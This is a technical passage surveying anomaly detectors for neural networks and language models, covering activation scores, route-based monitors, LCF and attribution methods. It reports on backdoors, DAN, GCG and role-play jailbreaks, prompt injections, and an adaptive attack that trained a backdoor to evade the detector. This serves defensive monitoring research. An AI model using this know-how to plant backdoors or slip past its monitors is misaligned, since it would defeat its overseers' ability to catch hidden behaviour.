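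Researchers have used the Mahalanobis distance on image classifiers since at least 2018, usually with a separate average for each class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the distance counts every direction, although most are irrelevant to a given anomaly. This weakness gets worse in large networks. With 4,096 independent directions, the squared distance of a normal run averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 90. An anomaly of 10 standard deviations in one direction adds only 100, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. With 50 directions, including the right one, the same anomaly would be almost impossible to miss.

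Knowing which 50 to keep is difficult. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best exposed a particular kind of unusual image, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one kind made the detector worse at finding others, so a developer who doesn't know what the anomaly will look like can't choose directions this way.

### Other descriptions of the trusted runs

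A single average can also misdescribe the trusted set. If half the trusted runs have an activation near −10 and the other half near +10, the average is 0, and a run at 0 gets the lowest possible score although no trusted run came near it. One remedy is to fit several Gaussians, one for each cluster. Another is the local outlier factor, which drops the average altogether and compares a run with its nearest trusted neighbors:

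1. Find the k trusted runs closest to the new run.
2. Measure the distance to each neighbor, but if the neighbor's own k-th nearest neighbor is farther away than the new run, use that larger distance instead. This keeps very close pairs from distorting the result.
3. Average these distances and take the inverse, which gives the density around the new run.
4. Divide the average density around the neighbors by the density around the new run.

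A score near 1 means that the activations around the run are about as densely packed as those around its neighbors. If the average distance in step 3 is 2 for a new run but 0.5 for each of its neighbors, the new run's score is 4. In a looser cluster, where the distance is 4 for both the new run and its neighbors, the score is 1, even though this run is farther from its neighbors than the first run is. The developer has to store the activations of every trusted run to use this method.

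Reconstruction error uses an autoencoder trained only on trusted runs. The score is ‖h − ĥ‖, the distance between the activations h and the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ. For example, if two activations are always equal on trusted runs, an autoencoder with one feature learns the diagonal line. It reconstructs (3, 1) as (2, 2), an error of about 1.4. But it reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, so the score misses runs that are extreme in a familiar direction. An autoencoder trained on all kinds of text would be a poor choice because it might have learned to reconstruct the anomalies too.

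A normalizing flow is a network that transforms activations, reversibly, into a variable z = f(h) with a simple known distribution q. The probability density of the original activations is then

log p(h) = log q(f(h)) + log |det(∂f/∂h)|

where the last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space. A low density counts as anomalous. In principle, a flow can describe a distribution of any shape, whereas the Mahalanobis distance assumes a single rounded cloud.

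A better description of the trusted runs doesn't guarantee a better detector, though. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal runs follow a Gaussian centered on 0 and anomalies one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring runs by their distance from 0, the true center of the normal runs, gives an AUROC of 0.86, because normal runs far below 0 get high anomaly scores too. Moving the assumed center infinitely far below 0 raises the AUROC to 0.92, but choosing that direction requires knowing where the anomalies are. Rescaling the activations unevenly also changes their density, even though it has no bearing on the mechanism.

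Johnston and colleagues also included an even simpler score in their comparison, the number of sparse autoencoder features that were active on a run but had never been active on any trusted run. In the pharmacy exam with the stray double spaces, the spacing feature C would add 1 to this count. The score is easy to investigate because you can look up the features it counted. But it would miss a mechanism that combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

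Normal runs also activate new features. Suppose a dictionary contains 5,000 rare features, each active on one normal run in a thousand. About 61% of them will not appear in a trusted set of 500 runs, so a typical normal run will activate about three features absent from the trusted set. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, instead discard the rare features. Their simplest method groups safe runs into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to a new run, and adds up the new run's differences from that cluster's average, counting only the most frequently active features. Discarding the rest raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but made no difference on a Llama model.

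That result comes from detecting harmful content, which probably changes many common features at once. The same choice could work very badly for detecting a backdoor, because the first features it removes are those that are never active on trusted runs.

These scores often give similar results despite their different formulas. Johnston and colleagues found that, across datasets and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the count of new features. Chen and colleagues also found small differences when they fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples and tested them on harmful requests, hate speech and attacks designed to bypass safeguards. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.903 for several Gaussians, 0.904 for their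 clustering method and 0.909 for a version based on reconstruction error.

The Mahalanobis distance is weaker at low false-positive rates than these averages suggest. With 5% of safe runs flagged, it detected between 41% and 64% of the unsafe runs, depending on the model. A probe trained on labeled unsafe examples detected 91–96%.

### Which layer and which token

In the toy airplane classifier, a detector that records only the output can't distinguish the ordinary airplane from the checkerboard. A detector that records the input can, but it responds to the checkerboard whether or not the network uses it. Only the middle layer shows that a different neuron led to the output. A large network has dozens of layers, and the developer doesn't know in advance which ones will show the anomaly.

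Chen and colleagues chose layers in the middle to late part of each model without tuning the choice, reasoning that features relevant to safety have formed by then but the model hasn't yet narrowed its activations down to the next word. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, give a more precise rule for probes. They train a probe on every layer and take the earliest layer whose AUROC is at least 95% of the way from chance to the best layer's. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the threshold is 0.88. The rule needs no examples of anomalies, but it picks a layer that is informative about the property the probe was trained on, and an unknown anomaly may show up in a different layer.

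The best layer to score depends on the kind of anomaly and on the model. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the final layer of an image model was best for detecting some unfamiliar objects, while earlier layers were better for textures and for blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures. For backdoors in language models, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal is strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2, and that it is concentrated in directions along which activations hardly vary on clean runs.

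One can therefore score every layer and combine the results. Because the raw scores have different scales, the usual first step is to subtract each layer's average on trusted runs and divide by its standard deviation. If an anomaly raises the score by 4 standard deviations in 3 of 30 layers, the average over all layers rises by only 0.4. That rise is still noticeable if the layers' scores vary independently on normal runs, because their average then has a standard deviation of 0.18. If the scores rise and fall together, the average has a standard deviation of nearly 1, which hides the anomaly. Treating the 30 scores as a new list of activations and computing their Mahalanobis distance accounts for these correlations.

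Johnston and colleagues found that combining layers raised the local outlier factor's detection score from an average of 0.855 on single layers to 0.999 in one case, but left it at 0.583 in another. Mallen and colleagues instead trained a probe for truth on each layer and computed the Mahalanobis distance on the list of probe outputs. This replaces thousands of activations per layer with one number, but it misses any anomaly that leaves the probe outputs unchanged.

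Karmacharya and colleagues also averaged their scores over layers, and compared each picture only with trusted pictures that had the same predicted class. Comparing within a class fits the definition of a mechanistic anomaly better than comparing with all trusted runs, and it keeps a rare but legitimate answer from looking anomalous just because most trusted runs ended in a different one. On a transformer image model, their method averaged an AUROC of 0.924 on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, compared with 0.894 for the best alternative. On an older type of network, it beat the best alternative by only 0.003.

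A language model also produces activations at every token. Most detectors use the last token's activations, because each token receives information only from the tokens before it and so only the last can draw on the whole text. Averaging over all tokens instead can erase an anomaly. If an activation is 0 at every token of a normal run and alternates between +3 and −3 on an anomalous one, both runs average 0. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a similar example.

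In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on seven kinds of misbehavior left out of its training. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the guard model alone caught 38.8% of the bad ones on average. Adding a Mahalanobis distance based on the last token raised this to 44.8%, but averaging over tokens raised it only to 39.3%. The last token may have an unusual advantage here, because the guard model had learned to output its classification there.

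The last token can be that of the prompt or of the model's reply. A developer who records activations at the end of the prompt can stop the model before it answers, but her detector can't take the answer into account. Chen and colleagues recorded them at the end of the reply, after the model had already written its answer.

### LatentBiopsy

LatentBiopsy shows how little a detector of this kind can need. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, built it from 200 harmless prompts, with no harmful examples. The method records the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and finds the direction c, of length 1, in which the 200 sets of activations vary most. For any prompt with activations h, it then computes the angle

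θ = arccos(h · c / ‖h‖)

The angle does not depend on the length of h, which tends to grow from layer to layer. If c is (1, 0), then (3, 4) and (6, 8) are both at an angle of 0.93 radians (53 degrees) to c. The anomaly score is the negative log-probability of θ under a Gaussian fitted to the angles of the 200 prompts. It rises with the square of θ's distance from their mean, measured in standard deviations.

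Llorente-Saguer tested the method on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, each in three versions. The base version had only learned to predict text, and the chat version had learned to follow instructions. The third was "abliterated", which means that somebody had removed the direction responsible for refusals from the chat version's weights, so that it could no longer refuse. The test compared 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection with 520 new harmless prompts from the same source as the first 200. The angles are in radians, with standard deviations in parentheses:

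| Model | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 1.16 (0.27) | 1.81 (0.03) | 0.964 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 1.18 (0.27) | 1.80 (0.03) | 0.950 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, abliterated | 1.18 (0.27) | 1.80 (0.03) | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 1.82 (0.19) | 1.36 (0.03) | 0.959 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat | 1.76 (0.18) | 1.32 (0.04) | 0.942 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, abliterated | 1.90 (0.25) | 1.30 (0.05) | 0.937 |

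Harmful prompts have unusually large angles in one model family and unusually small ones in the other, so a detector that checked only for large angles, or only for small ones, would have failed on half the models. In all six models, the method also perfectly separated harmful requests from 250 XSTest prompts that sound aggressive but are harmless (AUROC 1.000). Scoring takes less than half a millisecond per prompt. About 100 harmless prompts were enough for an AUROC above 0.90 at nearly every layer, and using more than one reference direction made the results worse.

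The AUROC figures are somewhat optimistic, because Llorente-Saguer chose the layer by its performance on the same harmful prompts that appear in the results. The bias is probably small, since every layer scored above 0.88. Even if the figures are accurate, there would be many false alarms, since on the best model a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful prompts also flags about 7% of the harmless ones.

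It is more worrying that the angles of the harmful prompts vary five to nine times less than those of the harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks the simplest explanation is that AdvBench requests share a sentence template, which produces nearly identical activations at the last token. If so, the detector may be recognizing a style of writing. Harmful requests with varied wording would test this, as would models from outside the Qwen family.

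### An unusual computation or an unusual topic

Even if LatentBiopsy responds to harmful meaning rather than to a template, it would still be a detector of unusual topics. It would flag a chat model that refuses a request for bomb-making instructions, even though the model is doing what its developers trained it to do, by its usual mechanism for such requests.

The abliterated models provide indirect evidence on this point. Removing the refusal direction changes how the model responds to harmful requests, but it changed the AUROC by at most 0.005. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the models represent harmful intent separately from the mechanism that produces refusals. This is useful for filtering prompts, since an attacker who disables refusals doesn't disable the filter. But it casts doubt on using the score for mechanistic anomaly detection, because a large change in the model's responses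 hardly affected it. The evidence isn't decisive, since Llorente-Saguer fitted a new reference direction to each version and the change may take effect after the recorded token.

The guard model experiment is even further from testing mechanisms, because Feng and colleagues recorded the guard model's activations as it read a finished conversation, not those of the model that wrote the replies. Their detector can find conversations unlike those in its training data, but it doesn't measure the computation that produced the replies.

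A network can use a familiar mechanism and still produce activations far from those in the trusted data. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the trusted data reduced the rate to 7.6%. This is encouraging for anyone who can anticipate new kinds of harmless input, or tolerate the false alarms until they have collected a few examples.

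Chen and colleagues found the same problem when they added two new kinds of harmless text to their test. The AUROC of their clustering method fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. On three of the six models, harmless runs usually scored higher than unsafe ones. They brought the AUROC back to at least 0.962 by adjusting the scores in each cluster, but this requires examples of the anomalies, since the adjustment used 1% of the unsafe runs as well as 1% of the new harmless ones.

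The assumption can also fail the other way, when an abnormal run leaves its activations among the normal ones. No formula applied to those activations can recover a difference that isn't in them. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Feng and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their guard model, where conversations with extremely flattering replies produced activations much like those of its training conversations, and adding the Mahalanobis distance helped relatively little.

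In other cases the difference is present but the score gives it too little weight. This may have happened with the software engineer's biography that turned Gemma hostile, since another method could distinguish those runs.

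## Scoring a run by its route through the layers

The activations at one layer show the state of a run at that point, but not how the run reached that state or which of the activations the answer depended on. Another family of detectors stores the routes that trusted runs take through the network and checks whether a new run took one of them. These detectors differ mainly in what they record as the route.

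### Stored on/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, designed a monitor, with self-driving cars in mind, that warns when a network's decision has no precedent in its training. After training the network, they ran the training images through it again. For each correctly classified image, they recorded each neuron in a layer close to the output as 1 if it was active and 0 if it wasn't, and they stored these patterns separately for each class. The monitor compares a new image's pattern with those stored for the predicted class. It counts how many neurons differ, called the Hamming distance, and warns if no stored pattern is within a small distance of the new one.

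Suppose the layer has five neurons, the trusted patterns for "airplane" are 11010, 11000 and 01010, and the monitor tolerates one difference:

| New run | Distance to 11010 | Distance to 11000 | Distance to 01010 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11011 | 1 | 2 | 2 | pass |
| 00101 | 5 | 4 | 4 | flag |

With no tolerance, the monitor accepts only 3 of the 32 possible patterns. A tolerance of one raises this to 13, and a tolerance of two raises it to 25. With a tolerance of three, the monitor accepts every pattern except 00101, so it is almost useless.

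Cheng and colleagues tested a network that reads handwritten digits, monitoring 40 of its neurons. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last column follows from their other figures:

| Differences tolerated | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% | 16% |

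Cheng and colleagues stress that every warning is genuine, in the sense that the pattern is missing from the stored set. But even at a tolerance of two, about two-thirds of the warnings were for images the network had classified correctly. Some of those might still have been mechanistic anomalies, but the test measured only errors, so we don't know how many were.

Exact matching fails in large networks because n neurons have 2ⁿ possible patterns. That is about a trillion patterns for 40 neurons and a 1,234-digit number for 4,096. Suppose each neuron has an independent 1% chance of differing from the nearest stored pattern on a normal run. The chance of an exact match is then 67% with 40 neurons and about one in 10¹⁸ with 4,096, because a run through the larger network typically differs at 41 neurons.

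Storing the patterns is also a problem. Cheng and colleagues used binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure that is quick to search but becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they suggested monitoring only the neurons with the largest gradients, meaning those where a small change most affects the predicted class's score. In a traffic sign network, they monitored 21 of the 84 neurons in one layer.

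Later monitors required a less exact match. Some store only the lowest and highest value that each neuron took in training, according to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a survey. Others keep the bits but count mismatches, which computers do very quickly, instead of using decision diagrams. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record which interval the neuron's value falls in.

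Ranges take only two numbers per neuron, but like a Mahalanobis distance that ignores covariance, they miss unusual combinations of individually normal values. With intervals, the survey also notes, the Hamming distance no longer has a clear meaning. If four intervals in order have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, moving from the second to the third changes two bits, as many as moving from the first to the last.

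### Tracing the route backward

A pattern of bits shows which neurons were active, but not which ones led to the answer. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, took an idea from software engineering, where programmers record which instructions a program executes. They extract what they call an effective path:

1. Start at the output neuron of the predicted class.
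2. Multiply each incoming activation by its weight to get its contribution. Keep the smallest set of connections that together supply at least half of the neuron's value.
3. Repeat this for every neuron that a kept connection comes from, back to the first layer.

If a neuron has a value of 10 and its inputs contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, the path keeps the first two, because 4 alone is less than 5, half the neuron's value. For each class, the detector stores every connection that appears in the path of any correctly classified training image. A new image's score is the share of its own path that lies within the stored path of its predicted class, and a low score is suspicious. For example, if 150 of the 200 connections in the image's path are in the stored path, the score is 0.75.

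In the toy airplane classifier, scoring by route corrects the mistake that came from using plain distance. The enormous airplane reaches the output through h₁, as every ordinary airplane does, while the checkerboard goes through h₂, which is in no stored path.

Qiu and colleagues found that different classes use partly different routes. In a small digit classifier, the stored paths of two digits overlapped by about half on average. They tested the detector on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered, usually imperceptibly, to make the network misclassify them. For attacks that didn't aim at a particular wrong class, the AUROC was 0.92–0.95 on the digit classifier and roughly 0.82–0.89 on two larger photo classifiers.

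These figures depended on some knowledge of the anomalies. Qiu and colleagues used 10% of the adversarial images to decide how much weight to give each layer and each path. The detector also traced a path back from the class that the network ranked second, because an altered image often still has its true class in second place. Extraction was also slow. Tracing the full path through ResNet-50, one of the larger networks, took 68 seconds per image, while tracing only the last few layers took 0.83 seconds.

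Each trusted image can add connections to the stored path but never remove any, so the detector becomes more permissive as the trusted set grows larger and more varied. A single contaminated image can also make the detector permanently treat a bad connection as normal.

### Checking each step between layers

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the route as a series of steps from one layer to the next. It compares this to a security check for ordinary software, which verifies that a program reaches each instruction from a permitted place. NIC uses only normal runs to fit two kinds of model, one for the usual activations at each layer and one for the usual step between each pair of neighboring layers.

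Modeling the steps directly was impractical because a single layer could have 802,816 neurons. Ma and colleagues attached a small classifier to each layer and trained it to predict the final label from that layer alone. The step model then learns which pairs of successive predictions are normal. In their example, normal pictures sometimes produce a prediction of "bat" at an early layer and "bird" at the next, but a jump from "dog" to "bird" would be suspicious.

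A network with R hidden layers needs 2R − 1 such models, plus one to combine their outputs. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes NIC as slow for this reason. Much of the checking can run alongside the network, which kept the overhead Ma and colleagues measured to less than 10% on small networks and 18–28% on large ones.

NIC was tested against eleven kinds of attack. On handwritten digits, it caught every altered image and flagged at most 3.8% of normal ones. On large photographs, it caught over 90% of altered images in most cases but flagged 7% to 16% of normal ones. It also caught every triggered image in three networks with backdoors. Detection there depended on the step models, because the layers' guesses looked normal up to the layer the attacker had modified and then changed abruptly.

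Topological evolution dynamics (TED) compares a new run directly with the trusted runs instead of using the trained classifiers. At each layer, it ranks the trusted runs by how close their activations are to the new run's, and records the rank of the closest one that belongs to the class predicted for the new run. An outlier detector fitted to the ranks of normal runs then checks whether the new run's ranks across all layers are unusual. *TED-LaST* (2025) explains this method and introduces a variant designed to resist attackers who adapt to the defense.

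Suppose a five-layer network labels a picture of a cat as an airplane because the picture contains a checkerboard trigger. Its ranks might be 40, 35, 28, 2 and 1, since its activations stay close to those of other cat pictures until the backdoor takes effect. An ordinary picture of an airplane might have ranks of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Ranks don't depend on how large a layer's activations are, so they can be compared across layers. TED also doesn't need triggered and normal runs to occupy separate regions at any one layer, an advantage that *TED++* (2025) emphasizes.

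But TED would probably miss a checkerboard on a picture of a real airplane. The picture's activations would be close to those of other airplanes at every layer, even if the network relied on the checkerboard for its answer. The more recent *NeuroTrace* (2026) records more of each run, as a graph of how activations develop across layers, and reports that detectors trained on these graphs generalize to other types of adversarial attack.

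### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

NIC and TED both need a predicted class, which a language model writing free text doesn't have. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), published in April 2026, needs only the activations from 200 clean examples. It records the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, and works as follows:

1. For each layer, subtract the stream before the layer from the stream after it: δ = h_after − h_before. In a transformer, this difference is what the layer added.
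2. Score each layer by the Mahalanobis distance of δ from its average on the clean examples, ignoring covariance within the layer.
3. Standardize each layer's score by its mean and standard deviation on the clean examples. This gives a list z with one number per layer.
4. Combine the layers into D, the Mahalanobis distance of z from its average on the clean examples. This time the distance takes covariance into account, through P, the inverse of the covariance matrix between layers.
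5. Withhold the answer if D exceeds a threshold.

Differences between layers help locate a change. If layer 3 adds something unusual that stays in the residual stream, a detector that scores the activations themselves may flag every later layer as abnormal. LCF measures an unusual step at layer 3, and at later layers only if the change also makes their updates unusual.

The models have 28 to 48 layers, so 200 examples give a rather noisy covariance matrix in step 4. LCF therefore applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which estimates the shrinkage strength from the data. To set the threshold, it leaves out each clean example in turn, recomputes P from the other 199, and scores the one left out. The threshold is the score that 10% of the clean examples exceed.

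*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* tests the method on four models against backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The backdoors make a model write negative replies or refuse requests. Each of these two behaviors is planted in seven ways, which makes 56 combinations across the four models. The jailbreak prompts are meant to get around a model's safeguards by including a string of gibberish (GCG), telling the model to act as an unrestricted AI (DAN), or using softer role-play. The prompt injections hide an instruction in an email or a piece of code that the user has asked about.

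| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Backdoor attacks that got through** | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| False-positive rate | 12.4% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| **DAN jailbreaks caught** | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **GCG jailbreaks caught** | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| **Role-play jailbreaks caught** | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| **Harmful requests without a jailbreak caught** | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
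| False-positive rate | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |
| **Text injections caught** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Code injections caught, in questions about code** | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 15–17% | 13–14% | 14% | 15–19% |

LCF added less than 0.1% to the running time. It also caught every code injection in emails, where code looks out of place.

One backdoor accounts for much of the failure on Llama-3 and the larger Qwen model, where about 77% of its attacks got through. The paper leaves it out of the headline averages because on Llama-3 its behavior also appeared on clean inputs, and the Qwen failure looked the same. Leaving it out lowers the averages to 4.2% and 1.3%, and is a reasonable way to isolate hidden backdoors. But backdoor behavior on clean inputs can also be a sign of a contaminated trusted set, and a developer who didn't read the clean outputs would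 get no warning from the detector.

The false-positive rates all exceed the intended 10%, which the paper attributes to having only 200 clean examples. Another possible cause is that leaving out an example changes only P, while the averages and standard deviations in steps 2 and 3 still include it. The clean examples may therefore score slightly too low. Even at 12%, LCF withholds the answer to about one normal request in eight.

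Combining all the layers reduces the risk of relying on one layer that misses many attacks. A version that used only the third-from-last layer let through 14.2% of backdoor attacks on the smaller Qwen model, compared with 0.9% for the full version, but it did slightly better than the full version on Gemma. The difference was larger when an attacker trained the backdoor on Llama-3 to keep its score low. Under moderate pressure to lower the score, one attack got past the single-layer version 97% of the time and the full version 15.5% of the time. Under stronger pressure, another attack got past the full version 76.5% of the time.

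The jailbreak and injection results are weaker evidence about mechanisms than the backdoor results, because the models were ordinary ones given strange text. Jailbreaks caused the largest deviations in the first few layers, where we would expect unusual wording to have an effect. Length doesn't explain the injection results, since longer injections raised the score less. But clean examples of general instructions didn't work as a trusted set for email or code, so LCF also responds to the kind of text. It barely separated wrong answers from right ones on questions about common misconceptions, with an AUROC between 0.475 and 0.580. A mechanistic anomaly detector need not catch such mistakes, since a model can make them by its usual mechanism.

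### Measuring what the output depended on

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* also compares LCF with LLMScan, which skips each layer in turn, replaces tokens one at a time, and records how the output changes. On harmful requests without a jailbreak, LLMScan reached an AUROC of 0.986 on Llama-3, against 0.647 for LCF. LLMScan learned from labeled examples of those requests, so the gap may have little to do with what each method measures. It also needed 65–113 passes through the model for every prompt.

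Attribution patching estimates similar effects with far less computation. The developer first picks a number M that summarizes the output, such as how much higher the model scores "yes" than "no". For each component, such as a neuron or an attention head, she also picks a replacement a′ for its activation a, perhaps its average on trusted runs. The true effect of the replacement is

Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

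with all later layers recomputed. Measuring it directly is called activation patching and takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching instead uses the gradient g, which is the rate at which M changes as a changes:

estimated Δ = g · (a′ − a)

A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, supplies g for every component at once.

Adding a third neuron to the toy classifier shows why the result is closer to the path taken than the activations are. The neuron responds to red skies, which no trusted picture has, and doesn't affect the output. The trusted averages are then 0.5, 0 and 0.

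| Run | Activations h₁, h₂, h₃ | Effects of replacing each one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airplane | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0, 0 |
| Airplane at sunset | 1, 0, 5 | −0.5, 0, 0 |
| Checkerboard on empty sky | 0, 1, 0 | +0.5, −1, 0 |

The sunset has the strangest activations of the three runs, but its effects are identical to the ordinary airplane's because nothing unusual about it influenced the answer. The checkerboard's effects stand out because the output depended on h₂. Johnston and colleagues believe they were the first to use such effects as features for detecting anomalies, and they had mixed results on their models with faulty rules.

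The estimate assumes that M changes linearly, so it can be badly wrong. If M = a² and the replacement changes a from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with measured effects for the connections between components and found a fairly weak match (R² = 0.27), with estimates typically about twice the measured effects. *AtP* (2024) examines another kind of error, which attention causes. When a head attends almost entirely to one token, a small change makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero even if a full replacement would shift the head's attention to another token.

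Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, and not to the component itself. Their correction adds

½ δᵀHδ

where δ = a′ − a and H contains the second derivatives of M. For M = a², this adds the missing 4. The ratio of the correction to the original estimate also indicates when to distrust an estimate. Here it is 4/4 = 1, which means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The correction takes one more backward pass, and a version that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2, just four components carried 80% of the error, according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), so measuring a few components exactly might be enough.

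A detector can tolerate some of these errors, such as an estimate that is always double the true value, because it compares runs with one another. A false zero is more serious because it can hide the component that a backdoor works through. The developer also has to choose M, which is easy for a yes-or-no question but much harder for a long reply that may turn harmful at any point.

### Familiar parts, unfamiliar purpose

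Even a perfect record of the route can't prove that a run is normal. In the simplest case, which Ma and colleagues illustrate, an altered picture activates the same neurons as a normal picture of class B, but to different degrees, so the network answers A. A monitor that recorded only which neurons were on or off, and pooled those patterns across classes, would accept the picture. NIC therefore models the activations as well as the steps.

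Recording the values doesn't solve the problem when one component does the same job for different reasons. Suppose a language model answers questions about contracts using attention heads that copy a name from the relevant clause. Then somebody leaves an answer key in the document, and the same heads copy the name from there. They affect the answer as they usually do, and a detector that records how much each head mattered doesn't record where the head copied from. Read's backdoored formula is a harder case still, because none of its components receives a rare combination of inputs.

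Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers and months. A path detector focused on those neurons would correctly accept a question about months, but it would also accept a run that used them to calculate how much money to skim from an account.

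## Comparing a run with trusted examples or a trusted copy

Detectors that record activations or routes compare a run with a stored description of normal runs. Functional attribution instead makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether they affect the run's answer in the same way as the answers from trusted runs. Activation-matched finetuning trains a second model to imitate the first on harmless text, then looks for inputs on which the imitation fails.

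### Runs that react together

In the toy airplane classifier, the output is a × h₁ + b × h₂, where the weights a and b are both 1. A small change to a changes the output for every airplane, ordinary or enormous, but not for the checkerboard on an empty sky. A small change to b affects only the checkerboard. You could pick out the checkerboard without knowing what either neuron does, by changing both weights many times and noting which outputs rise and fall together.

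Keenan and colleagues apply this idea to real networks. They measure confidence with the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A run in ordinary use comes without a correct answer, so they use the model's own:

φ(w) = −log p(ŷ | x; w)

Here x is the input, w is the weights, and ŷ is the model's answer before any change to the weights. Correct and incorrect answers are therefore treated the same way.

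Four changes to the weights are enough to show the arithmetic. The invented numbers below are the losses after each change, compared with those of one trusted run:

| Run | Losses | Covariance | Correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1, 2, 3, 4 | | | |
| A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10, 40, 20, 50 | 12.5 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

Run A's loss rises in step with the trusted run's, so their correlation is 1. For run B, subtracting each run's average of 2.5 leaves −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the trusted run and 0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −0.5 for run B. The products of these pairs are −0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and −0.75, which add up to 0. The correlation is therefore 0, and the detector would flag run B.

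Run C shows why the choice of measure matters. It follows the trusted run less closely than A does, but its covariance is five times as large because its losses swing so widely. Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous runs do tend to swing more, so they normally use correlation, which ignores the size of the swings. They also tried the concordance correlation coefficient:

2 Cov(u, v) / (Var(u) + Var(v) + (mean of u − mean of v)²)

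This also penalizes differences in average and spread.

### From influence functions to covariance

Functional attribution builds on influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how much one data point affects a fitted model. In machine learning, they estimate which training examples are responsible for an output. The direct method would be to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for every example. An influence function estimates the effect of giving example i slightly more weight in training:

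influence of i on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ measures how the example's loss changes with each weight, and ∇φ does the same for the output of interest. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 1 along the second. A training example with gradient (2, 0) then has an influence of −(1 × 2)/4 = −0.5 on a question with gradient (1, 0). The negative sign means that counting the example more heavily in training would lower the question's loss. The example has zero influence on a question with gradient (0, 1), because the example and that question depend on different weights.

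The Hessian of a model with 2 billion weights has 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. Worse, the formula divides by zero if the loss doesn't curve in some direction, and large networks have many such directions. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation that works on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence becomes more abstract in larger models, but that it falls to almost nothing when key phrases appear in the opposite order.

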